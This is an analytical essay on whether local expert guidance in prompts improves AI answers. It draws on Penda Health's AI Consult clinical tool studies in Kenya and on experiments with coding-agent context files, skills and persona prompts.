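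Clinicians could rate each response with a thumbs up or down. About 13% of ratings were negative in the first two weeks, and between 4% and 7% were negative in later weeks. The revisions probably contributed to the drop, but clinicians rated only one response in eight. Penda also made the tool much faster during the same month, after finding that alerts arrived too late to be useful.

Some bad alerts came from the software rather than the prompt. During testing, when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the software sent their half-finished notes to the model, which often returned another red alert. Engineers fixed this by changing when the software called the model. If Penda had loosened the threshold instead, it would have lost useful alerts without fixing the fault.

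Penda also disagreed with its clinicians at times. During the first month, they left many red alerts unresolved. Penda reviewed these alerts, judged them generally sound, and coached the clinicians to act on them. Other complaints remained at the end of the study, including one from a clinician who still received red alerts for prescribing injections, even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A clinician would understand that exception at once, but a prompt writer won't think to include it until somebody runs into the problem and reports it.

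### When the experts disagree

So far, each team has treated its experts as if they would give the same answer. The Penda study provides a way to check whether they would, because two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the sampled visits. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

Korom and colleagues measured agreement on whether an error was present with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

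kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the raters always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.26 for history, 0.29 for investigations, 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment.

The study's error rates imply that physicians found a treatment error in roughly half of all visits. Two people who each flagged half the visits at random would agree on about 50 out of 100. With a kappa of 0.22, the physicians would agree on about 61. Some of the disagreement comes from the cut-off, since one physician may score a visit 2 and another may score it 3. But in about a third of pairs, the scores for treatment differed by two points or more.

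These physicians had training, reference examples for every score and regular question sessions, but they saw only the written record, and just 29 of the 108 came from Kenya. Penda's own clinicians, who share a workplace and know its constraints, might agree more often. The low values still make it risky to base a prompt on one expert's view. If a single physician defines what counts as a treatment error, an equally qualified colleague might judge many cases differently. The model would then apply the first physician's view in every clinic, and a reader of the prompt could not tell that other physicians had disputed it.

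Before writing an instruction, an operator can look for such disputes by asking two or three practitioners to judge the same cases separately. If they agree, the instruction can be firm; if not, the operator may have to choose a policy or use a yellow alert that leaves the decision to the clinician. In San Francisco, Kothari and colleagues used disagreements between annotators to decide which questions were worth the social workers' time. A majority can be wrong, so a vote is a more reliable way to decide what the prompt should contain than to establish what is true.

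### Local facts, local habits and local errors

People who argue for local guidance often assume that local experts know best. That assumption is most convincing for local facts. For example, Penda's staff know which tests their clinics can do, and anyone can confirm this by checking the equipment.

A local habit is a way of working that has become normal in one place, whether or not anyone remembers a good reason for it. Penda accommodated the habit of taking short histories by loosening the threshold for red alerts. It opposed the habit of completing the record after the patient had gone to collect medicines, because the advice then came too late to use. Clinicians would have described both habits as normal practice, so Penda had to decide which one the tool should accommodate.

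A local practice is an error if it harms patients or wastes treatment, however common it is. Korom and colleagues cite research that found low adherence to national guidelines across Kenya's health system, including frequent overprescription of antibiotics. If an engineer asked clinicians what they usually give for a cold and copied the answer into a prompt, the assistant might approve the prescriptions that Penda wants it to catch.

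Experience does not always correct such errors. In Penda's follow-up calls, 12.3% of patients given only appropriate medicines had sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those given medicines that a physician had rated inappropriate. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. But it fits a familiar pattern in which patients expect medicine and are more satisfied when they get it. A clinician who prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic may therefore see a patient who seems content and conclude that the treatment was right.

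PATH's division of labour offers some protection. The nurses described what happens in their clinics, other clinicians wrote answers, and a panel of experts judged the models' answers against national standards. But a guideline can depend on equipment that a clinic does not have. A clinical officer who treats suspected pneumonia without a chest X-ray may be adapting sensibly to a clinic that has no X-ray machine, while one who prescribes an antibiotic for a cold has no such reason. The engineer has to ask why they do these things as well as what they usually do, because both may describe their usual practice with equal confidence.

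## Controlled tests of expert content and expert personas

Collecting local guidance takes practitioners' time, so an operator needs to know whether the finished text improves the assistant's answers. The most direct test is to give one model the same tasks with and without the text. Everything else has to stay the same, because an operator who adds the text and switches to a newer model at the same time cannot tell which change helped.

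Most experiments of this kind come from software engineering, where a program can check whether the work is correct. In medicine, researchers have more often compared models with clinicians or tested prompts that give the model a professional role.

### What models get right on their own

A line in a prompt can correct an answer only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* gives some idea of how much room there is for correction. The researchers put 507 of the Kenyan nurses' scenarios to five models and compared the models' answers with the clinicians'. Six family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. For alignment with medical guidelines, the clinicians averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72.

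All five models received the same short prompt. It gave each model the role of a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, with instructions to give advice suited to a community nurse and to use local guidelines "where appropriate". It contained no guideline text and no information about drugs or equipment, so whatever the models got right about Kenyan practice came from their built-in knowledge. Because every model received the persona, the benchmark cannot show whether the persona helped.

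The gap between the models and the clinicians is also hard to interpret. The clinicians wrote by hand, and their median answer was 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Longer answers can cover more of a guideline's recommendations. The clinicians were advising trained nurses, so they could reasonably leave out basic steps. More than half of the clinicians had less than a year of experience. The physicians who scored the answers often disagreed, with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near-agreement, ranging from −0.10 to 0.55.

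The clinicians did much better on regional, cultural and resource-specific factors, averaging 4.33, though the best model averaged 4.86. A high score here means the advice seemed suitable for Kenya in general. If a scenario does not list the pharmacy's stock, the physician scoring the answer cannot tell whether the nurse could get the recommended drug.

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison in Rwanda, using questions from 101 community health workers and again giving every model the same prompt. All five models outscored local general practitioners and senior nurses. The best model, Gemini 2 Flash, beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. In Kinyarwanda, one model produced unusable answers and the other four scored about 0.15 points lower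 than in English.

Both studies compared models with people, not prompts with each other, but they suggest that pasting a well-known guideline into the prompt would add little to a recent model's answers. This does not apply to facts about a single clinic, because no guideline contains them.

### Context files for coding agents

A coding agent is a model that can read a project's files, run commands and edit code. Many software projects include a context file, such as AGENTS.md, with text instructions that the agent reads when it starts work. People who know the project can use this file, like a clinic's system prompt, to explain local practices. They might include the command that runs the tests or the naming rules for new code.

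*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context files help coding agents. The researchers used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real problems from popular Python projects. None of those projects had a context file, so the researchers had each agent write one. They also assembled 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already written context files. Four agents each attempted all the tasks with no file and with a model-written file. They attempted the new tasks a third time with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed a fixed set of tests.

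The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved. A step is one action, such as running a command or editing a file. The last two columns are averages across the four agents.

| Tasks and context file | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 Mini | Qwen3-30B | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9% | 56.6% | 47.7% | 31.1% | 34.4 | $0.48 |
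| SWE-bench Lite, model-written | 58.7% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 32.4% | 36.8 | $0.57 |
| New tasks, no file | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% | 31.2 | $0.46 |
| New tasks, model-written | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% | 35.2 | $0.56 |
| New tasks, developer-written | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% | 34.6 | $0.55 |

On average, the model-written files lowered the success rate by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite and two points on the new tasks. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points, but a difference that large would occur about one time in five even if the files had no effect. The gap of about four points between the developers' files and the model-written ones is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.038). Both kinds of file increased the cost by roughly a fifth.

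The agents followed the files, but the files made little difference to success. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Most files included a project overview, but this did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner, presumably because they can list the folders themselves.

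Much of the text was also redundant with the projects' other documentation. Model-written files had not helped while the agents could read that documentation, but when Gloaguen and colleagues deleted it, the files raised success by an average of 2.7 points across the three agents they retested.

An ablation on GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern. The researchers removed the overview, the tool instructions or the testing instructions from the model-written files, one category at a time. No removal significantly changed the success rate, but removing the testing instructions reduced the cost per task on the new tasks from $0.47 to $0.37. An operator who measured only accuracy might have kept those instructions and missed the extra cost.

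*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer models. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted 15 tasks from three projects, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times in each of three conditions: with no guidance, with the full context file in its prompt, and with a set of topic files it could consult when needed. Claude succeeded in 53.3% of attempts with no guidance, 55.6% with the full file and 55.6% with the topic files. Codex's rates, in the same order, were 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%.

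This experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. Khatri calculates that it would have detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take between 120 and 200 tasks. The cases where the agent's code failed only a few tests are more informative. In one, the agent built a complete optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, the task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, not knowledge of the project. A maintainer could have written a line about renewing tokens early, but only if they had anticipated that somebody would need it.

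One fact did change how Claude worked. The context file for the opshin project includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average time per attempt fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed it after the fact, so it needs a separate test. It still illustrates how a true and unexpected fact can save time without changing whether the agent succeeds.

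Differences in the files' content may also help explain why researchers disagree about cost. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that context files cut agents' average output length and average time per task by about 20%, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents took more steps and cost more. The two experiments used different tasks and measures. Even with the same tasks and measures, an instruction to run more tests will probably add work and a warning about a slow test may remove some, so there is no reason to expect every context file to have the same effect.

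### A preference the model cannot guess

Tests of whether code works can miss much of what a local instruction is meant to achieve. Suppose a project's developers prefer new code to return a task's ID as text ("1") rather than as a number (1). Either version works, so a test that accepts both will pass whether or not the agent knows the preference.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, measured this kind of choice separately. They built a small project in which all the existing code did the opposite of what they wanted, then asked agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol to add a feature. They tested two preferences, the one about identification numbers and one about how to package a response. Without guidance, the agents never made the preferred choice in 60 attempts. With a written rule that stated the preference and its priority over the existing code, they produced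 working code with the preferred choice in 59 of 60 attempts. With only a code example, they did so in 38 of 60. In four real open-source projects, a rule in the context file raised the figure from 0 to 117 out of 120.

Across all conditions in the small project, 238 of the 240 attempts passed the tests, so the written rule would have appeared useless if Zhu and colleagues had measured only that. This limits what the earlier experiments can show about developers' files, which often contain conventions that no test checks. Gloaguen and colleagues themselves conclude that context files are useful for specifying non-standard practices.

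GPT-6 Sol followed the code example in all 30 attempts, but Sonnet 4.6 followed it in only 8 of 30. An example does not specify whether it overrides other information in the model's input. A clinic that conveys its lack of a CT scanner only through a sample referral may therefore get different results from different models. Adding a sentence that states this directly would be an easy precaution.

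### Instructions from experts and from models

Some agents can also use skills, which are folders of instructions for a type of task, often with scripts or reference documents. The agent sees a short description of each skill and loads the rest if the skill seems relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested human-curated skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, using 18 combinations of models and agent software. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a much larger gain than Gloaguen and colleagues or Khatri measured for context files.

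Two features of the design probably contributed to the difference. Skills can include working scripts, so an agent may benefit from a finished tool as well as from an expert's knowledge. The organisers also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average probably overstates how much a skill would help on a randomly chosen task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a control with irrelevant text of the same length.

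The gains were 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to training data, which covers programming well but contains less about specialised procedures such as processing scientific signals. The most useful skills supplied details that an agent could not easily infer, such as quirks in a data source or the exact format of a file. The skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, for example by prescribing a heavy procedure where the agent's usual method worked better.

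Skills of compact or standard length raised success by about 20 points, but comprehensive documentation raised it by only 0.7. Longer skills may belong to harder tasks, so shortening them would not necessarily produce the larger gain. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) reports that some human-written skills in the collection missed the main difficulty of the task and explained things that agents could already do.

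Li and colleagues also asked three of the agents to write their own skills before attempting the tasks. Their success fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using no skills, while human-curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some of the self-written skills contained confident errors. But the agents also failed to find some of the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task, so the drop can't be attributed to the quality of the text alone.

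A model can write better instructions if it has more evidence to work from. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent studied records of attempts at a task, revised the skill to address the failures, and submitted each revision to an independent reviewer. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna had a success rate of 60.7% with the revised skills, compared with 56.4% with human-curated skills. The agent was the same kind of model as the one using the skills, so its advantage came from evidence about what went wrong. A clinic could supply similar evidence by recording which alerts its clinicians reject and why.

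Unlike a line in the system prompt, a skill can go unused because the agent fails to load it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load, and again when researchers mixed in irrelevant ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents usually found the right skill, but each task came with its own small set of skills.

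### What an expert persona changes

A persona prompt can be a single sentence, so it would be an easy substitute for expert content if it worked as well. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini under four conditions. The first used no role, and the second named a general expert, such as an economist. In the third, a search program picked the closest match from 38 specialist roles. In the fourth, the search program produced a shortlist and a second model chose from it. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which condition had produced them.

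The average scores were almost identical, ranging from 4.35 to 4.39, and the condition without a role scored highest. The personas did change the style of the answers. Between the first condition and the fourth, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy did not improve, scoring 4.05 without a role and 4.01 with the chosen specialist.

The chosen specialist scored slightly higher than no role on questions that asked for advice, such as what to do about chest pain (4.40 against 4.38), but lower on questions that asked for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation (4.32 against 4.44). In medicine the specialist also had a small advantage, partly because its answers were more cautious. A persona makes answers longer and adds professional vocabulary, which may raise the scores given by a model acting as judge even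 when the answers show no more expertise. GPT-4o mini is also an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) turned a dental guideline on preserving the living tissue inside a damaged tooth into 26 yes-or-no statements. Four models judged each statement with and without the sentence "You are an experienced endodontist" (an endodontist is a dentist who specialises in this tissue). Average accuracy stayed between 91% and 97%.

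The persona affected each model's errors differently. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected 10.2% of the statements that the guideline supports, up from 3.7%. Such an error could lead a dentist to perform a root canal on a tooth that a gentler treatment might have saved. DeepSeek V3 wrongly accepted fewer unsupported statements (6.3%, down from 10.3%) and no longer rejected any supported ones. GPT-5's error rates barely changed.

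None of these shifts was statistically significant, and the sample was smaller than it looks because the analysis covers nine answers to each statement in each condition. Gemini's increase was only seven wrong answers, and a single statement could account for all of them. The results do not show that a persona harms any particular model, but they give operators no reason to assume that it will make a model more accurate. Güngör Us and colleagues also note that their prompt contained no guideline content, so it tested only the effect of assigning a role.

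### Why content and persona need separate tests

If a clinic adds a persona and expert content at the same time and the answers improve, its staff may credit the persona. Another clinic may then copy the persona without the facts that improved the answers. A useful fact could also make the advice more accurate while the persona makes it harder to read. If users' overall ratings then stay the same, the clinic might delete both.

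Four versions of the prompt are enough to separate the two effects. The table below uses a question about a patient with a serious head injury at a clinic without a CT scanner. The answers are illustrations, not test outputs.

| Version of the prompt | What it adds | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | Order a CT scan |
| Persona only | "You are an experienced emergency physician" | Order an urgent non-contrast CT scan, with a list of warning signs |
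| Content only | "This clinic has no CT scanner; advise referral if the patient needs a scan" | Refer the patient now to a hospital with a scanner |
| Both | The persona and the fact | Refer the patient now, with a list of warning signs to watch for on the way |

The persona adds detail in both cases, but only the fact changes where the patient goes. If the clinic tested only the first and last versions, it could not tell these effects apart. A fifth version, with irrelevant text of the same length as the fact, would test whether extra text alone changes the response. None of the experiments above used this full design. The persona studies tested roles without local facts, and the coding studies tested instructions without varying a persona.

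The table also shows why the largest gains should come from true statements that the model does not already know. If a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, perfect instructions can correct at most ten answers. A reminder of something the model already applies corrects none, and may do harm by drawing the model's attention away from a better method, as some skills did.

The experiments broadly fit this explanation. Context files helped more when the other documentation was removed, and a written rule had its greatest effect on a preference that agents could not have guessed. Skills helped most in fields that training data probably covers less well. But these comparisons come from different experiments, and the researchers did not measure what a model knew about each line before adding it. An operator can check this by asking the model the relevant question several times without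 the line. If every answer is correct, the line probably only makes the prompt longer.

### How far the results on code apply to clinics and schools

A coding agent can look up much of what a context file tells it. For example, it can open a project's configuration file to find out which testing tool the project uses. Penda's model receives only the prompt and the patient's record, so it cannot check whether the clinic has a scanner. In this respect it is more like the agents whose documentation Gloaguen and colleagues deleted, which suggests that local facts could be more useful in a clinic than in a well-documented software project.

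Similarly, a pupil who asks for help with long division may not say which method the class has learned, and a model that teaches a different one could confuse the pupil even though its arithmetic is correct. The teacher can name the method in one line, which a persona such as "You are an experienced mathematics teacher" leaves out. If the persona also produces deeper but less clear answers, as in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, it may suit a ten-year-old less well than no persona.

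Other differences make the results harder to transfer. A coding agent can run its program, see an error and try again, which may compensate for a missing or poorly worded instruction. A clinical assistant usually gets no such feedback before the clinician reads its advice. Success is also easier to measure in code, because a test gives the same result every time. The physicians who graded Penda's visits often disagreed about whether a treatment was wrong, so a clinic would need more cases to detect an improvement of the same size.

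The percentages therefore do not carry over to healthcare or education. None of SkillsBench's eight fields covers either, and trials with patients and pupils have mostly tested whole tools instead of single lines of a prompt. The reasoning that a line helps less when the model already knows its content should carry over better, since it does not depend on the subject. By that reasoning, Penda's one line about Zefcolin probably improves the answer when a clinician prescribes the syrup more than its much longer rule on dehydration does for a child with diarrhoea, because GPT-4o probably already knew the WHO guidance on dehydration. Removing each from the prompt in turn and comparing the answers could test this.

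## Results in clinics and classrooms

When Penda tested AI Consult on real visits, half its clinicians got the whole tool and the other half worked without it. A difference between the two groups could come from the local guidance in the prompt, but also from GPT-4o's built-in knowledge, the coloured alerts or the coaching Penda gave its staff.

Two studies at Penda compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. In the first, physicians found fewer errors in the records of clinicians who had the tool. In the second, patients of clinicians with the tool did not clearly recover better. A classroom experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the prompt, because two groups of pupils used the same model with different instructions.

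### The 2025 study of clinical errors

Korom and colleagues studied Penda's rollout of the tool in 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. They describe it as a quality-improvement study, but Penda assigned clinicians at random within each clinic. The analysis covers 57 clinicians with AI Consult and 49 without it. The total is 39,849 visits in the abstract, but the two groups in the flow diagram add up to 39,579. For the clinicians without the tool, the software still ran the model on every visit but hid the alerts, so Penda could count how many they would have received.

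Physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the results for the main period, which began on 1 March, next to those for the first month, when Penda was still revising the prompts.

| Type of error | Reduction in the main period (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 | 16.7% |
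| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 | 4.3% |

These reductions are relative. The figures for treatment imply that physicians found an error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would mean almost 29,000 fewer with a treatment error, but nearly half would still have one.

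Visits to the same clinician tend to resemble each other, so a hundred visits to one clinician give less information than a hundred visits to different clinicians. When Korom and colleagues adjusted for this and for differences between clinics and patients, the reductions for diagnosis and treatment barely changed. The reduction for history fell to 25.3%, and the reduction for investigations was no longer statistically significant.

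Korom and colleagues attribute much of the improvement after the first month to coaching. In March, Penda began having colleagues champion the tool and showing clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved. At the start of the study, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. The share later dropped to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. But Penda also improved the prompts and sped up the tool during February, and clinicians had more time to get used to it. Comparing the two periods cannot separate these causes, and the first month's estimates for diagnosis and treatment are too imprecise to rule out a similar effect from the start.

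### Better notes or better care

The physicians rated written records, so some of the improvement may come from better notes. A clinician who tells a mother when to bring her child back, but does not write it down, gets a lower score than one who records the same advice. AI Consult prompts clinicians for missing details, and by the end of the study the notes of clinicians who had it had a median length of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group.

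Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 and o3, also rated the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors and o3's showed 19.1%, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this could reflect Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. Clinicians who had spent weeks adjusting to one language model's feedback may have learned to write notes that other language models rate highly.

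But better notes cannot explain all of the improvement, because physicians also found fewer wrong medications in the group with the tool, and when a clinician deletes an unnecessary antibiotic from the treatment plan, the pharmacy should no longer dispense it. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of their visits in which the first response at any stage was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Visits took more of clinicians' time with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

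Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. When Penda called them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered, and the study was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size.

Penda's staff also filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, five about the group without the tool and seven about the group with it. Each group had one death that might have been preventable. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the software generated several red alerts but hid them from the clinician. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen levels died. The tool had recommended oxygen, but this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on screen, and nobody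 knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but it found three in which the tool failed to prevent harm. In one of these, a woman in early pregnancy received a drug that was unsafe for her.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. The raters did not know who had the tool, which makes it harder for either organisation's interests to have affected the scores. Both still had reasons to want a good result, so a trial with other funding was valuable.

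### The 2026 randomised trial

That trial began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report results from all 16 of Penda's clinics. They randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda was developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

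The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unexpected emergency or higher-level care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians then reviewed each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure with the tool, so the adjusted result suggests a benefit, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

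### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. The raw odds ratio compares the two groups directly:

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

This calculation ignores which clinic each patient visited. Some clinics may see sicker patients, or patients who are more likely to come back. If such a clinic contributes more patients to the group with the tool than to the group without it, the group with the tool can have more failures even if the tool helps. The invented figures below show an example with two clinics.

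| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A, with sicker patients | 75 of 3,000 (2.5%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| B, with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 83 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients come from clinic A. An adjusted analysis mostly compares patients within the same clinic, so it gives an odds ratio of about 0.8.

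The real trial had this kind of imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585, and Kawangware 329 and 24. The adjustment also accounts for individual clinical officers, so one officer with many patients and many failures influences the result less than in the raw totals.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it depends more on the statistical model than it would if each clinic had similar numbers of patients in both groups. Kawangware, for example, had 329 patients with the tool and only 24 without it. In a separate analysis by clinic, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the model pulls the estimates for clinics with few failures towards the overall average.

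In absolute terms, the adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The abstract concludes that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", but the range includes a worthwhile reduction, so it is more accurate to say that the trial did not establish one. Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The failure rate without the tool was almost exactly what they had assumed, so the plan's weakness was expecting such a large effect.

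### Why fewer errors might not help patients much

Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits from the trial and, as in the first study, preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. The odds of a better rating for clinicians with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the notes.

Several factors may explain why this did not clearly improve patients' health. In both groups, about 98% of patients had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Many common illnesses in primary care get better on their own, even when the clinician prescribes the wrong drug. Other errors take longer than two weeks to affect health. A child with untreated anaemia may seem no worse on day 14, so a trial of this length would miss most of the benefit of finding it.

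The control group may also have been unusually good. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback. Some of the clinical officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study, and may have learned to avoid the errors that triggered red alerts. A configuration error also gave some of them access to the tool for a time, and officers in the same clinic could talk to each other. All of this would make the two groups more alike.

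The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, so the tool may have had less effect than during Penda's coaching campaign. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although the statistical test suggested that visits with the tool were slightly longer. The difference was much smaller than in the first study, perhaps because clinicians worked faster or because they spent less time on the alerts.

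The tool made little difference to antibiotic prescribing for patients with a fever of at least 38°C, of whom 76% received antibiotics with it and 79% without it. Across all patients, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost $0.04 per patient. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of software and staff time, so it does not show that the tool saves money overall.

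Physicians who read a record afterwards cannot examine the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a model. Physicians at the clinic then assessed the plans written before and after feedback without knowing which was which, and the researchers also used laboratory tests. These checks make it harder to mistake a well-written plan for a correct one. According to the study's AEA RCT Registry entry, the team refined the prompt in extensive piloting, partly to stop the model from relying on too many laboratory tests. The model used that prompt whenever it gave feedback, so the comparison measures the effect of the feedback as a whole.

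### How safe the red alerts were

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate, 424 as mostly so, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 as clearly so. The last two groups make up 4.2% of the alerts reviewed.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision justified in only 284 cases. The panel had approved of more than nine in ten alerts, so much of the lost benefit probably came from clinicians who ignored good advice or acted on only part of it. Better wording in the prompt might help if the alerts were unclear, but not if the patient had already left.

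Even a small share of bad alerts matters in a tool that interrupts often. At a rate of 4.2%, a clinician who saw ten red alerts a day would get an unsafe or inappropriate one roughly every two or three days, and would have to recognise it among many good ones. The review covered only red alerts, so it did not measure how often the model returned green for a dangerous prescription. Such a miss could be more harmful than a bad alert, because the green check mark would give the clinician no reason to look again.

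In their earlier review of the tool's first version, Agweyu and colleagues found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 responses (7.8%). Most concerns were minor, but 37 were major. The most common problem was an inappropriate medication. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 67 of the 115 cases, but follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. In 118 visits, the tool's advice reduced a risk present in the clinician's own notes.

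The fall from 7.8% to 4.2% may not be due to better prompts, because the first figure covers long responses that clinicians had asked for and the second covers short alerts about problems the model classified as serious. The physicians also used different rating scales. A fair comparison would test both sets of prompts on the same patient records and have the same physicians rate the responses.

### Malnutrition and the limits of an instruction

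One of the trial's secondary outcomes relates to one line of the prompt. In the 2025 version, Penda instructed the model to make sure clinicians listed malnutrition as a diagnosis if a child had a low weight for their age or a yellow or red upper-arm measurement. If the line worked as intended, more of these children should have received the diagnosis.

The trial found no clear change in malnutrition diagnoses. Among eligible children under five, clinicians diagnosed malnutrition in 49 of 130 (38%) with the tool and 43 of 120 (36%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.64. Referrals to a nutritionist were also similar, at 34% with the tool and 29% without it. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary of the plan from before the trial, already lists malnutrition in young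 children among the conditions to study, so the researchers did not pick this outcome because of its result.

The interval is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm, so 250 children were too few to settle the question. If the line has little effect, there are at least three possible reasons. The clinician may not have measured the child's arm. Penda's prompt for vital signs describes this measurement as recommended but not mandatory, and in its example a missing measurement gets only a yellow alert. The measurement may have been in the record, but the model did not raise an alert. Or the model may have raised a red alert and the clinician left the diagnosis unchanged, as happened with many other alerts.

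Each explanation needs a different remedy. In the first case, Penda could make the measurement mandatory, and in the second, it could rewrite the instruction. In the third, the instruction would already be working, and the clinicians would need coaching. The logs of what the model received and returned could show which explanation is right, but the outcome figures alone cannot.

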